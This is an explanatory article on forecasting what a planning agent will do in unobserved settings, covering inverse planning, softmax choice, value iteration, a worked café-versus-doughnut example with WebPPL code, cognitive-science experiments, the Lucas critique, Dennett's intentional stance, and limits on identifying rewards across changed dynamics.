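# Predicting what a planning agent will do in settings absent from the data

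## What does it mean to predict an agent by simulating it somewhere new?

Predicting an agent by simulation means forecasting what a person, an animal or a machine will do in a place where nobody has observed it. A modeller uses records of the agent's past choices to infer what it probably wants and believes, then has a computer plan as the agent would in a description of the new place. The planned behaviour is the forecast. Cognitive scientists call the inference step inverse planning, and machine-learning researchers call a closely related method inverse reinforcement learning.

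Suppose a woman walks to lunch every working day, and her phone has logged three months of her routes and restaurants, all in one neighbourhood. Her employer then moves to another part of the city, and a restaurant owner looking for a site there wants to know where she will eat. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a very similar case, in which a simulated walker on a small street grid can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut chain.

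### The parts of the model

The walker is the agent. Her environment consists of the streets and restaurants, the moves open to her at each corner, and the results of each move. A state describes her situation at one moment. At its simplest, this is the corner where she stands, but it can also include the time of day and which restaurants are still serving. An action is something she can do in a state, such as walking one block north. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ when she takes action a in state s, usually written T(s′|s,a). This rule is nearly trivial for someone on foot, who walks a block north and ends up one corner further north, but not for a driver in traffic.

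A reward is a number for how much the agent wants or dislikes an outcome, such as 5 for a vegetarian lunch and −0.1 for each block walked. Economists call it utility. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so the walker's policy gives how likely she is to turn each way at each corner. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the standard model, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This model is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

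The reward by itself does not settle which way she should turn outside the office, because no lunch is waiting at the first corner in either direction. What matters there is the total reward she can expect after each turn, and this is the quantity Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) P(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over every next state s′ and every action a′ available in it. The planner is the part of the model that solves this equation. It can work backwards from the restaurants, first valuing the corners next door to a meal, then the corners one block further out, and so on until it reaches the office. The equation also contains P(a′|s′), the agent's own later choices, so a planning agent needs some expectation of what it will itself do further down the road.

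People do not always take the best route, and most modellers therefore let the planner choose with some randomness. The usual rule is softmax choice,

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and the probabilities at each corner add up to one. If turning north has a value of 2 and turning east a value of 1, then at β = 1 the walker turns north with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73, and at β = 3 with probability 0.95. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows without limit she always takes the better turn. Only the difference between the two values counts, so adding 10 to both would change nothing.

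Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, use this softmax rule as a "soft" principle of rationality, in which β covers both imperfect planning and unexplained detours. This is convenient, but it leaves one parameter to account for a lot. Evans and colleagues object that people often depart from the best plan systematically, because of false beliefs or temptation. Such errors push choices in a particular direction, whereas softmax noise only scatters them.

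### Why a record of habits does not travel

Suppose the phone log is so long that it determines the walker's policy exactly at every corner it covers. If she turns left at one corner on nine days out of ten, the best forecast for that corner tomorrow is a 90% chance that she turns left. But the log has no entries for corners near the new office, so it can't be used alone to predict her turns there. A planner can predict them from her reward and the new street map. It computes Q for each move at each corner, and the softmax rule turns those values into a full policy, including for streets where neither the walker nor the modeller has been.

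The same gap can appear without a move across town. If builders close a passage on her usual route, the old policy still predicts that she will walk into the hoarding. Arora and Doshi note that even a small change in the dynamics, such as more noise in how actions turn out, probably makes a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward stays valid and at most needs extending to the new states. Baker and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier methods of action recognition, which learned a separate policy for each goal. These methods could recognise goals and imitate behaviour in a fixed environment, but they could not adapt the policy when the environment changed. They also needed a lot of data, because they did not assume rational planning, which would have helped fill in what the data left out.

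Two qualifications apply. The first concerns behaviour cloning, which means learning a policy directly from pairs of states and actions, without a reward or a planner. A neural network trained in this way will output something at an unseen corner as well, by treating it like the corners it resembles, and whether that does worse than planning is a matter for experiment. The other is that a reward travels only as well as its description. If the modeller has recorded that the walker assigns 5 to one named café, the number is as useless in the new district as the list of turns. For this reason modellers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

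R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a),

where the φs might stand for cuisine, price and minutes on foot, and the weights w for how much each matters to her. A restaurant that she has never seen still has a cuisine and a price. Arora and Doshi warn that the accuracy of the whole exercise depends on choosing features that capture what the agent cares about, and also on getting the dynamics right.

### How a setting can be new

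"New" covers several different changes, and they do not put the same parts of the model at risk.

| What changes | The walker's case | What carries over | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | She sets out from a client's office on streets she knows | Reward, beliefs, map, planner; the old policy too, at corners in the log | A policy for corners she never passed |
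| Layout or dynamics | Another district, or a closed street | Reward, planner | The new map, what she believes about it, and a new policy |
| Options | A kind of restaurant opens that the old district lacked | Planner, map, weights on familiar features | A reward for whatever is unfamiliar about the option |
| Information | She gets a phone map, or has never seen the district | Reward, planner, the true map | Her beliefs |
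| Wants | She gives up meat | Planner, map, beliefs | The reward |

A change of starting point is the mildest of these, and Baker and colleagues tested how people forecast one. Sixteen observers watched animations of a cartoon mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese, each time from a different place. In one condition the mouse ran more or less straight to the cheese, and in the other it first visited an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After each of four runs, the observers rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a start they had not yet seen. Observers in the direct condition always favoured the direct path. Observers in the detour condition favoured it just as much after the first run, which was identical in both conditions, but grew more confident in the detour with each further run. The result shows that people's forecasts from a new start depend on whether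 they take the goal to be "the cheese" or "the cheese by way of that spot".

A change in what the agent knows is the easiest to overlook, because the modeller usually has the complete map and the agent does not. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give an example in a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. Someone walks from home to a café that has already closed. If a modeller assumes that the person knew the opening hours, the trip suggests that the person likes walks, and Steinhardt and Evans point out that generalising from that inference to other situations can go wrong. The restaurant owner can make the same mistake when predicting behaviour from preferences. A planner that has the full map will send the walker straight to an excellent noodle shop in a courtyard, even though she may not discover it for a year.

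More observation of the old setting can't always fix this either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat a new setting as one where some variable has a different causal mechanism, or different unobserved influences, while the other mechanisms stay the same. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and it has learned exactly what each treatment leads to. It must then treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models (the agent's own representation of how actions lead to outcomes) that match the original data perfectly. Under one, the average benefit among the new patients is 0.8 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the second; under the other, it is 0.4 and 0.8. Even with unlimited data from the original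 setting, an observer could not tell which treatment the system would pick. More generally, they conclude that behaviour in one setting partly determines choices in another and can sometimes rule options out.

Predictions can also fail because the agent's wants have changed. If someone has become vegetarian, a planner using last year's reward will still give a high probability to the steak house, and a better map won't correct the error. Baker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the agent pursues one unchanging goal across environments, but said that, in general, goals may vary between them. The assumption is reasonable for predicting lunch over a few months, but much less safe over ten years or when the move itself changes what people like.

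A real move tends to involve several of these changes at once. The walker's new district has a different layout, unfamiliar restaurants and streets she doesn't know, so a forecast can fail there for any of three reasons, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

### Lucas and the rules that people change

Economists faced this problem when predicting the behaviour of whole populations. By the 1970s forecasters had large systems of equations, fitted to past data, that linked quantities such as income, consumption, prices and unemployment. The equations predicted the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare policies that nobody had yet tried. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these comparisons were invalid, however good the short-term forecasts were. The equations summarise how people decide, which depends on what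 they expect, and their expectations depend on current government policy. A new government policy therefore changes the equations themselves. The forecasters were doing the equivalent of recording the walker's policy in one neighbourhood and using it to make predictions in another.

Lucas worked through the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method treated any credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy sooner, so a temporary credit should have a much larger immediate effect. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, he estimated that the true effect of a frequent but always short-lived credit was about seven times the standard forecast. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, it was about 4.5 times the forecast. Both figures come from a simple model,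 and he expected the second to shrink somewhat once the model included the delays in real investment. We can conclude from these calculations that the error can be large, but not how large it is in any given case.

The remedy was to model what people are trying to achieve and how they form expectations, and to derive their new behaviour from that. Lucas himself said that outsiders can predict people's responses only when there is some confidence that both share a view of what is changing. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. Similarly, a forecaster who knows the walker's tastes perfectly still can't predict what she will do if he doesn't know what she expects to find around the corner.

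### Dennett and the attribution of beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to the idea by asking what it is to have a belief. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour can at least sometimes be predicted by crediting it with beliefs and desires, so the label depends on the predictor's approach as well as on the thing itself. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what an object will do. One can use its physics, or its design, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour it shows. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. His working rule for beliefs is to credit the agent with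 every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. By this rule, one would credit the walker with knowing about the cafés she has passed but not about the noodle shop in the courtyard.

Dennett saw that the strategy could become empty. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict every day that it will stay put. But the description doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A modeller who tries out rewards until the planner reproduces the phone log runs the same risk. This is one reason why forecasting behaviour in places outside the log is a much harder test than fitting the log closely.

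Dennett also did not expect the intentional stance to always predict an exact action. In a typical chess position many moves are legal and perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. The stance may not identify the one the opponent will play, but it can still narrow the possibilities a great deal. Softmax choice is similar, since it gives a probability for each action. Dennett also accepted that in some cases, such as self-deception, the strategy gives no stable answer about what a person believes or wants, because nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything.

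Baker and colleagues cite Dennett's intentional stance as their starting point and turn it into a calculation. Their approach differs from his mainly in how it determines the agent's desires. Dennett's predictor reasons about what an agent ought to want, while Baker and colleagues start with a range of possible goals and use the observed behaviour to calculate how likely each one is. They then predict what the agent will do in a new place by averaging over the goals that remain plausible.

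### Predicting a person and knowing what is good for her

A reward fitted to forecast an agent's behavior need not measure what benefits the agent. It is whatever set of numbers makes the planner behave as the agent does. Evans and colleagues describe a man who smokes every day, wishes he could stop and regrets each cigarette. A model that assigns cigarettes a high reward will predict his purchases very well but misrepresent what he values.

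A model that attributes a high reward for cigarettes to a smoker, and leaves out his wish to quit, can still forecast tomorrow's purchase at the same kiosk. But suppose a clinic opens next door and offers help with quitting. That model predicts that he will walk past, while a model that includes his wish to quit gives him a fair chance of going in. Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example in which a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days, and may well score higher than a better model with a few small errors. If the goal is cancelled, however, the model with the near-perfect score still predicts that the person will carry on with the task.

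## How is a planner fitted in one neighbourhood and run in another?

Baker and colleagues express the whole forecast as one weighted average. Let g stand for one possible account of what the agent wants, for example that the walker likes cafés better than doughnut shops. Then

P(new path | old path) = Σ_g P(new path | g, new map) P(g | old path).

P(g | old path) is the probability that g correctly describes what the agent wants, given the recorded path. P(new path | g, new map) is the probability that an agent with those wants would take the new path when planning on the new map. The modeller multiplies the two for each g and adds up the results. Statisticians call this weighted average a posterior predictive because its weights take the data into account. The modeller uses the same planner for both factors, first on the old map to infer which wants explain the recorded path, then on the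 new map to predict what an agent with those wants would do.

### From the phone log to a forecast

The modeller first lists candidate rewards. For the walker, there might be a few hundred, each assigning a number to every cuisine and to each block walked. The modeller then gives each candidate a prior probability, which is how plausible it seems before anyone looks at the log. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a simple goal is to reach a particular square, and a complex goal is to reach it by way of another square. Their prior favours simple goals by a fixed factor. Without such a preference, a modeller could explain every bend in a path by supposing that the agent wanted to visit the bend.

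Each candidate then needs a policy, which is usually computed by value iteration. The computer starts with an arbitrary value for every corner, say zero, then sweeps through the corners, recalculating each one's value from those of its neighbours. It repeats the sweep until the values stop changing. Suppose a café is worth 5, each block walked subtracts 0.5, and the walker always takes the best route. After one sweep the corner next to the café has a value of 4.5, and after two sweeps the corner beyond it has a value of 4, so the café's value spreads outwards by one block per sweep. Once the values settle, the softmax rule turns them into a probability for each move. Baker and colleagues calculate the values assuming that the agent will keep choosing noisily, so a corner where a wrong turn would lose a lot of value is worth less than it would be to a flawless walker.

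Listing every route and comparing them is impractical because the number of routes grows too fast. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016) show this in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book with runnable examples. Their agent moves on a line and can step left, step right or stay put, so the number of possible futures triples with every step. Three of the two-step futures (stay twice, left then right, right then left) end where they began, and a naive program solves the same remaining problem three times. If the program stores each answer for reuse, its running time grows polynomially with the number of states and steps instead of exponentially.

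With a policy for each candidate, the modeller can score the log. The probability of a path under a candidate is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The phone records the walker's positions but not the actions she chose, so for each step the modeller adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have taken her from one position to the next, although on a dry pavement there is only one such action. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the recorded paths under that candidate. The modeller scores each path on the map where it happened, so one log can combine walks from several neighbourhoods.

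To predict behaviour in the new neighbourhood, the modeller discards the old policies, keeps the candidates with their weights, and runs value iteration again on the new map. That map has to include the dynamics as well as the streets. In an example from the online book, a hiker called Alice gets 10 for reaching one peak, 1 for reaching another and −10 for falling down a steep hill, and loses 0.1 with each step. On firm ground she takes the short route along the top of the slope. When every step carries a 10% risk of slipping sideways, she first moves away from the slope and then takes the long way round, although her preferences haven't changed.

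The slips in this example are a property of the ground, whereas the randomness in softmax choice is a property of the hiker. To predict Alice's next hike, a modeller should therefore keep her β but not the wet hillside's slip rate. A modeller who mistakes her slips for carelessness will wrongly predict that she strays on dry ground too.

In the last step, the computer draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight, places a simulated walker outside the new office, and draws moves from that candidate's policy until she stops at a restaurant for lunch. After a few thousand runs, the share that end at each restaurant is the forecast. A policy covers every corner, including those the walker would rather avoid, so a run can continue even if she reaches one of them.

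### One lunch, worked through

The old office is on a single long street, with a doughnut shop one block east and a café four blocks west. Each block the walker covers subtracts 0.5 from her total reward, β is 1, and she doesn't turn back once she has set off. The modeller gives each of two possible rewards a prior probability of 0.5. A café-lover assigns 5 to the café and 3 to the doughnut shop, and a doughnut-lover assigns the reverse. The log contains one lunch, which she ate at the café. In the new district, the café is eight blocks away and the doughnut shop is two.

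| | Café-lover | Doughnut-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Old district: value of the café trip | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Old district: value of the doughnut trip | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Old district: probability of choosing the café | 0.622 | 0.029 |
| Probability of this reward after the café lunch | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| New district: value of the café trip | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| New district: value of the doughnut trip | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
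| New district: probability of choosing the café | 0.269 | 0.007 |

The café lunch is about 21 times as probable for a café-lover as for a doughnut-lover, so the probability that she is a café-lover rises from 0.5 to 0.955. The probability that she goes to the café in the new district is then 0.955 × 0.269 + 0.045 × 0.007, or about 0.26. The modeller is nearly certain that she prefers the café but thinks she will probably eat doughnuts, because reaching the café now takes three more units of walking than reaching the doughnut shop, and she prefers the café by only two units.

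If she does eat doughnuts on her first day in the new district, the probability that she is a café-lover falls only from 0.955 to 0.94, since a café-lover would usually have done the same. In general, the modeller learns more from a choice when the agent gives something up to make it. If her one recorded lunch in the old district had been at the doughnut shop next door, the probability that she is a doughnut-lover would have risen only to 0.72.

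The weaker evidence from the doughnut lunch also shows why the formula averages over candidate rewards. Suppose that after that lunch her office moves to a square where the café and the doughnut shop stand side by side. The chance that she picks the café is 0.12 if the modeller uses only the likelier reward, but 0.33 averaged over both. For the same reason, each simulated walker should keep one reward throughout. The probability that she picks the café on both of her first two days is then 0.23. A modeller who drew a new reward each morning would get 0.11, and would probably predict far too few regulars for the café.

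The result depends on numbers that the modeller assumed. Raising β from 1 to 3 lowers the forecast for the distant café from 0.26 to 0.05. Lowering the walking cost from 0.5 to 0.1 a block, with β still at 1, raises the forecast to 0.73 and removes the reversal. One lunch is weak evidence about which cost is right, so a careful modeller would include several costs and several values of β among the candidates, and accept that some combinations may fit the log equally well.

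Even the rule against turning back has a large effect. If a café-lover on the old street can turn round at any corner, and the softmax rule applies at each one, she ends up at the café on about 34% of trips instead of 62%. This is because the long walk west has more corners where she might change direction. A value of β that fits choices between whole trips is therefore wrong for a planner that chooses at every corner.

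### Why the reward must describe kinds of thing

The lunch forecast carries over to the new district only because it assigns rewards to any café and any block walked, not to particular addresses. The modeller therefore has to decide which things count as the same kind. In the online book, a character called Bob gets a reward of 3 from a vegetarian restaurant, 2 from a noodle shop and 1 from each of two doughnut branches. The branches have separate entries in the program, and their rewards match because the book assumes that Bob values any branch of the chain equally. That assumption would let a modeller predict his behaviour near a third branch, but it might be wrong if he goes to one branch for the seats by the window. Blocks may differ too, since walking one uphill in the rain may not have the same reward as walking a flat one. Narrower kinds describe the agent better but give the modeller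 more numbers to estimate from the same log.

The goals that Baker and colleagues model are closer to fixed locations. A simple goal in their maze is a particular square, and it carries over to a new starting point because the cheese stays where it was. The complex goals would be harder to transfer. If a mouse always runs through one unmarked spot in the middle of a box, a modeller can predict that it will do so again from another corner of the same box. In a different box, the modeller can't tell which spot the mouse will run through without knowing what drew it to the original one.

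### Infants and the missing obstacle

The idea that an observer might forecast this way came partly from experiments on babies. Baker and colleagues describe how the psychologists Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues showed one group of infants a coloured circle that "jumped" over an obstacle to reach another object. The height of the jump varied with the size of the obstacle, so the circle always took close to the shortest path. A different group saw the same curved jumps with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then watched scenes in which the obstacle stood to one side, and the circle either jumped as before or went straight across.

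The infants who had seen the circle clear an obstacle looked longer at the unnecessary jump. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected, so these infants seem to have expected the straight path, which they had never seen the circle take. The infants who had seen pointless jumps from the start looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. As in the walker's move across town, the goal stays the same while the map changes, and the efficient path changes with it.

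Baker and colleagues ran their model on slightly simplified versions of these scenes. Given paths over an obstacle, the model assigned a far higher probability to the straight path than to the curved one. Given curved paths with no obstacle, it assigned a high probability to a complex goal, reaching the object by way of a point on the curve, and about equal probabilities to the two test paths. The match is only qualitative, because looking times can show which of two scenes surprised a group of infants more but don't give a probability to compare with the model's.

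In another experiment by Gergely and colleagues, infants saw an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she was using them to hold a blanket around her. A week later, most of those who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, while most of those who had seen her hands busy pressed the box with a hand. Baker and colleagues explained this in the same way as the jumps. If the circumstances don't explain why someone used an inefficient method, the observer concludes that the method was part of the goal. Their model reproduced the pattern in a maze. After the same three curved paths, it favoured a straight path next if an obstacle had been present and a curved path if not.

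*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) draws the more general point from this line of research that infants given any two of the environment, the action and the goal could infer the third. Computing the posterior predictive takes two such inferences, first from an environment and an action to a goal, then from that goal and a new environment to a new action.

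### Adults and the unseen start

Unlike the infant studies, Baker and colleagues' experiment with the cartoon mouse could show whether forecasts shift gradually as evidence builds up, because the 16 observers gave a rating after every run, from 1 (definitely the direct path) to 7 (definitely the detour). Baker and colleagues had told the observers beforehand that the mouse had learned to run more or less directly to the cheese.

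Every run in both conditions passed through the same unmarked spot, so the mouse's goal could always have been "the cheese by way of that spot". The spot was more or less on the way to the cheese in the direct condition, but in the detour condition the mouse went out of its way to reach it on every run after the first.

Bayes' rule explains why the observers' confidence in the detour grew run by run. Suppose an observer starts by thinking the simple goal 20 times as likely as the complex one, and each detour is five times as probable under the complex goal. The first run, which contains no detour, leaves the odds at about 20 to 1. After the second run they are 4 to 1, after the third 0.8 to 1, and after the fourth about 1 to 6. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

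The model's predictions followed the ratings closely, but the test was not demanding. The model had only eight average ratings to fit, four in each condition. Baker and colleagues also had to convert the model's odds to the seven-point scale, using an S-shaped curve with two parameters fitted to those same ratings. They presented the fit as a graph and gave no correlation.

In a stronger version from the 2009 paper, twenty-three people watched an "alien" cross a simple maze to a marked goal, then rated how likely it was to take a direct or an indirect path from a different start. The eight conditions, with four runs in each, varied whether the alien took detours, whether a wall could explain them, and how far out of its way it went. A model whose candidate goals could include one stop on the way had a cross-validated correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings, meaning that it was tested on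 ratings left out of the fit. The correlation was −0.03 for a model with only a single final goal and 0.54 for a model that allowed the alien to change goals at any moment.

All three models used the same planner and the same update rule, and differed only in their list of candidate rewards. The model with a single final goal always predicted the direct path, whatever the alien had done before. The model with changeable goals treated each detour as a temporary change of goal, and then predicted more such changes at random places. In forecasting the walker's lunches, the list of candidate rewards deserves at least as much care as the calculation that follows.

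No single list was best in every experiment, though. In two of the 2009 paper's experiments, people judged where an alien was heading partway through its journey, and the model with changeable goals fitted their judgements best. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model made all the alien paths shown in an experiment. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements. A modeller can use the same calculation to choose between lists of candidates before making a forecast.

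These results show how people predict, but they can't be used to check whether the predictions come true, because the mouse and the alien were fictional and the experimenters drew their paths. The adults also predicted behaviour from a new start in the same maze, which is the mildest kind of novelty. Of these results, only those from the infant experiment with the obstacle are evidence about a changed layout.

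### Agent and inference in one program

The walker reasons about where to eat, and the modeller reasons about the walker. Probabilistic programming languages suit this two-layer structure because a program can make random choices and then compute how probable each outcome is, given some evidence. Evans and colleagues wrote their online book, at agentmodels.org, around one such language, WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript and runs in a browser. FHI, the Oxford institute where Owain Evans worked on the book, announced it as a guide to building richer models of human planning.

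The book treats planning as a kind of inference. In its simplest example, Tom wants pizza and can go to an Italian or a French restaurant. The program picks a restaurant at random and keeps only the cases in which Tom gets pizza, which leaves the Italian restaurant. To get softmax choice, the program keeps all the cases but gives more weight to those with higher value.

In this style, the whole café example takes a dozen lines:

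```
Infer({ model() {
  var reward = uniformDraw([{cafe: 5, doughnut: 3},
                            {cafe: 3, doughnut: 5}]);
  var choose = function(blocks) {
    return Infer({ model() {
      var place = uniformDraw(['cafe', 'doughnut']);
      factor(reward[place] - 0.5 * blocks[place]);
      return place;
    }});
  };
  observe(choose({cafe: 4, doughnut: 1}), 'cafe');
  return sample(choose({cafe: 8, doughnut: 2}));
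}})
```

`Infer` computes the probability of each result that the function inside it could return. The inner `Infer` represents the walker's planning. Its function picks a place at random, and `factor` adds the value of the trip to that choice's log probability, which gives the softmax rule with β = 1. The outer `Infer` represents the modeller's reasoning. Its function picks one of the two rewards at random, and `observe` weights that reward by how probable it makes the recorded lunch at the café. The last line gives the same walker the new district's distances and returns her choice. The program gives the café a probability of about 0.26, as the table did.

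The same function, `choose`, is used for both the old district and the new one, so fitting and forecasting must use the same model of the walker. A modeller who doubts one of the assumptions can replace it with another random draw. One of the book's programs takes as data somebody putting off a task day after day. It draws the reward for finishing and the amount of noise in the person's choices, and returns both with a forecast for the last day. It can also draw a discount rate, so that the candidates include hyperbolic discounters, who give extra weight to immediate rewards and costs.

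For a real street network, a planner that chooses an action at each corner must replace the single choice inside `choose`. The book does this with two functions that call each other. One chooses an action based on the values of the available actions, and the other computes those values from what the agent will choose next. Storing results keeps the calculation manageable on small grids.

WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, and the book's website uses a version frozen in 2019 so that its examples keep working. The approach has since moved to newer tools. For instance, Codec Lab's tutorial *Sequential Decision Making* uses FlipPy to rebuild the book's chapter on planning, and extends it to agents who plan with a simplified model of their surroundings.

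## When does past behaviour settle what the agent wants?

The café forecast compared two candidate rewards, a café-lover's and a doughnut-lover's, and a single lunch was nearly enough to distinguish them. Suppose the modeller adds a third candidate, a walker who doesn't mind distance and prefers the café by only 0.5. At the old office, the café trip is worth 0.5 more than the doughnut trip to both the walker and the café-lover. The café-lover prefers the café by 2 but loses 1.5 of that over three extra blocks of walking. Both therefore choose the café there with probability 0.62, though they can behave quite differently at other offices.

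| Office | Blocks to café | Blocks to doughnut shop | Café-lover picks café | Tireless walker picks café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old office | 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| New district | 8 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Both shops equally far | 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Side street near the old office | 5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If each of the three candidates starts with a probability of one third, the café lunch raises the café-lover and the tireless walker to 0.49 each, and the averaged forecast for the café in the new district is 0.44. A thousand more lunches at the old office would rule out the doughnut-lover but leave the ratio between the other two at its starting value, so the forecast would stay near 0.44. It would also depend on the modeller's prior. Someone who thought tireless walkers rare would get something closer to 0.27. Reporting the two remaining candidates' forecasts, 0.27 and 0.62, is therefore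 more honest than reporting their average.

Let d be how much more she values a café lunch than a doughnut lunch, and c how much she dislikes walking each block. The old log fixes only d − 3c, which is 0.5, but the forecast for the new district depends on d − 6c. A walker with c = 1 and d = 3.5 fits the log just as well and would choose the café in the new district only 8% of the time. Lunches from an office equally far from both shops would reveal d, and the modeller could then work out c from the old log. But each café lunch there would favour the café-lover over the other candidate by only 1.4 to 1, so if she is the café-lover, the modeller would need about 18 lunches on average to reach odds of 20 to 1.

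A walker who never made a mistake would eat at the café every day, and the modeller could conclude only that d is greater than 3c. A walker who occasionally has a doughnut by mistake also shows how close the decision is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. If an agent follows the softmax rule, its exact policy tells an observer how its reward ranks every possible policy in that environment. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer learns which policies are best but, outside a few special cases, not how the rest compare. The extra information from a softmax agent is reliable only to the extent that its mistakes really follow the softmax rule.

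### Moving the reward along the route

The log in the café example covers only one comparison. A different ambiguity remains even when the modeller knows the walker's policy at every corner.

Suppose that from one corner, action a takes the agent to place x, where she gets a reward of 1, and action b takes her to place y, where she gets 0. With β at 1 and no discounting, she takes a with probability 0.73. A different reward, which gives her 1 for taking a and nothing for arriving anywhere, has the same total for each trip. It therefore produces the same policy, and we can't tell which reward she has, however many walks we observe. If someone then swaps the streets so that a leads to y and b leads to x, she takes b with probability 0.73 under the first reward, but still takes a with probability 0.73 under the second.

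The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the whole family of such changes in 1999, and researchers now call it potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and replace the reward with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each move's reward now includes the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole route these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route (assuming the potential is zero once the route is over). The value of every action at a corner therefore falls by the same Φ(s). The softmax rule depends only on differences between those values, so the choice probabilities don't change. In the two-street case, a potential of 1 at x and 0 elsewhere moves her reward one step earlier, from arriving at x to turning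 into the street that leads there.

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) explains why a shaped reward fails once the dynamics change. The shaping terms cancel only if s′ in the formula is the state the action leads to. A reward fitted to states and actions assigns a single number to taking action a at this corner, and that number includes the potential of the old destination. A modeller who knew Φ could recalculate the number for the new map, but the data give only the total. Luo and colleagues try to prevent this by training a neural network to compute rewards from descriptions of states and actions that reveal as little as possible about the next state. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, their learned rewards matched the true rewards more closely than those of rival methods, though this doesn't guarantee success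 in other tasks.

A second ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose the café is full half the time, and she assigns 4 to getting a table and 0 to being turned away. On average the trip is worth 2. It would also be worth 2 if she assigned 3 to a table and 1 to being turned away, perhaps because she enjoys the outing. If her alternative is a sandwich worth 1, she sets out for the café 73% of the time under either reward. In a district where the café is full nine days in ten, the trip is worth 0.4 under the first reward and 1.2 under the second, so she sets out 35% of the time under the first and 55% under the second. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the rewards for particular outcomes that leaves each action's average reward the same.

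### What no method can guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when a combination of potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. They then ask whether a reward learned in one environment will work in another, under assumptions that make the observer's task easier. There are finitely many states and actions, and the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the agent's exact policy. The agent follows the assumed decision rule exactly, which may be softmax, the closely related maximum causal entropy rule, or optimal choice. The reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

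Under these assumptions, if the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even a single state, two rewards exist that produce identical behaviour in the old environment but have different optimal policies in the new one. So no method that relies on the old behaviour alone can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's choice affects what happens next in at least one state.

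A modeller can keep using the same reward when only the agent's starting point changes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a reward has the right optimal policies for one set of starting points, it has them for all. They assume that the agent could reach every state from the original starting points, so the observed policy already covers any new one. A real phone log has gaps, though, which the modeller must still fill in by planning.

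However small the change in environment, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can come arbitrarily close to ranking the new environment's policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate show this in a later paper, having presumed in their 2023 paper that a small change would do only a little harm.

Suppose the walker used a discount factor of 0.99, and the modeller has recovered a shaped version of her reward. He then uses it to predict what someone with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.98 will do. The potentials no longer cancel, and every move leaves a surplus of 0.01 × Φ(s′). If the potential at the doughnut shop's corner is 500, moving there earns a bonus of 5, as much as the café-lover assigns to the café. With a smaller change in the discount factor, a larger potential would produce the same bonus, and nothing in the old behaviour limits how large a potential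 can be.

These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that a typical forecast goes wrong. Few modellers would take seriously a reward with a hidden potential of 500 at one street corner, and a prior that favours simple goals, like the one Baker and colleagues used, would give it very little weight. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold once the modeller restricts which rewards are possible. In their example, if a single transition carries all the reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm.

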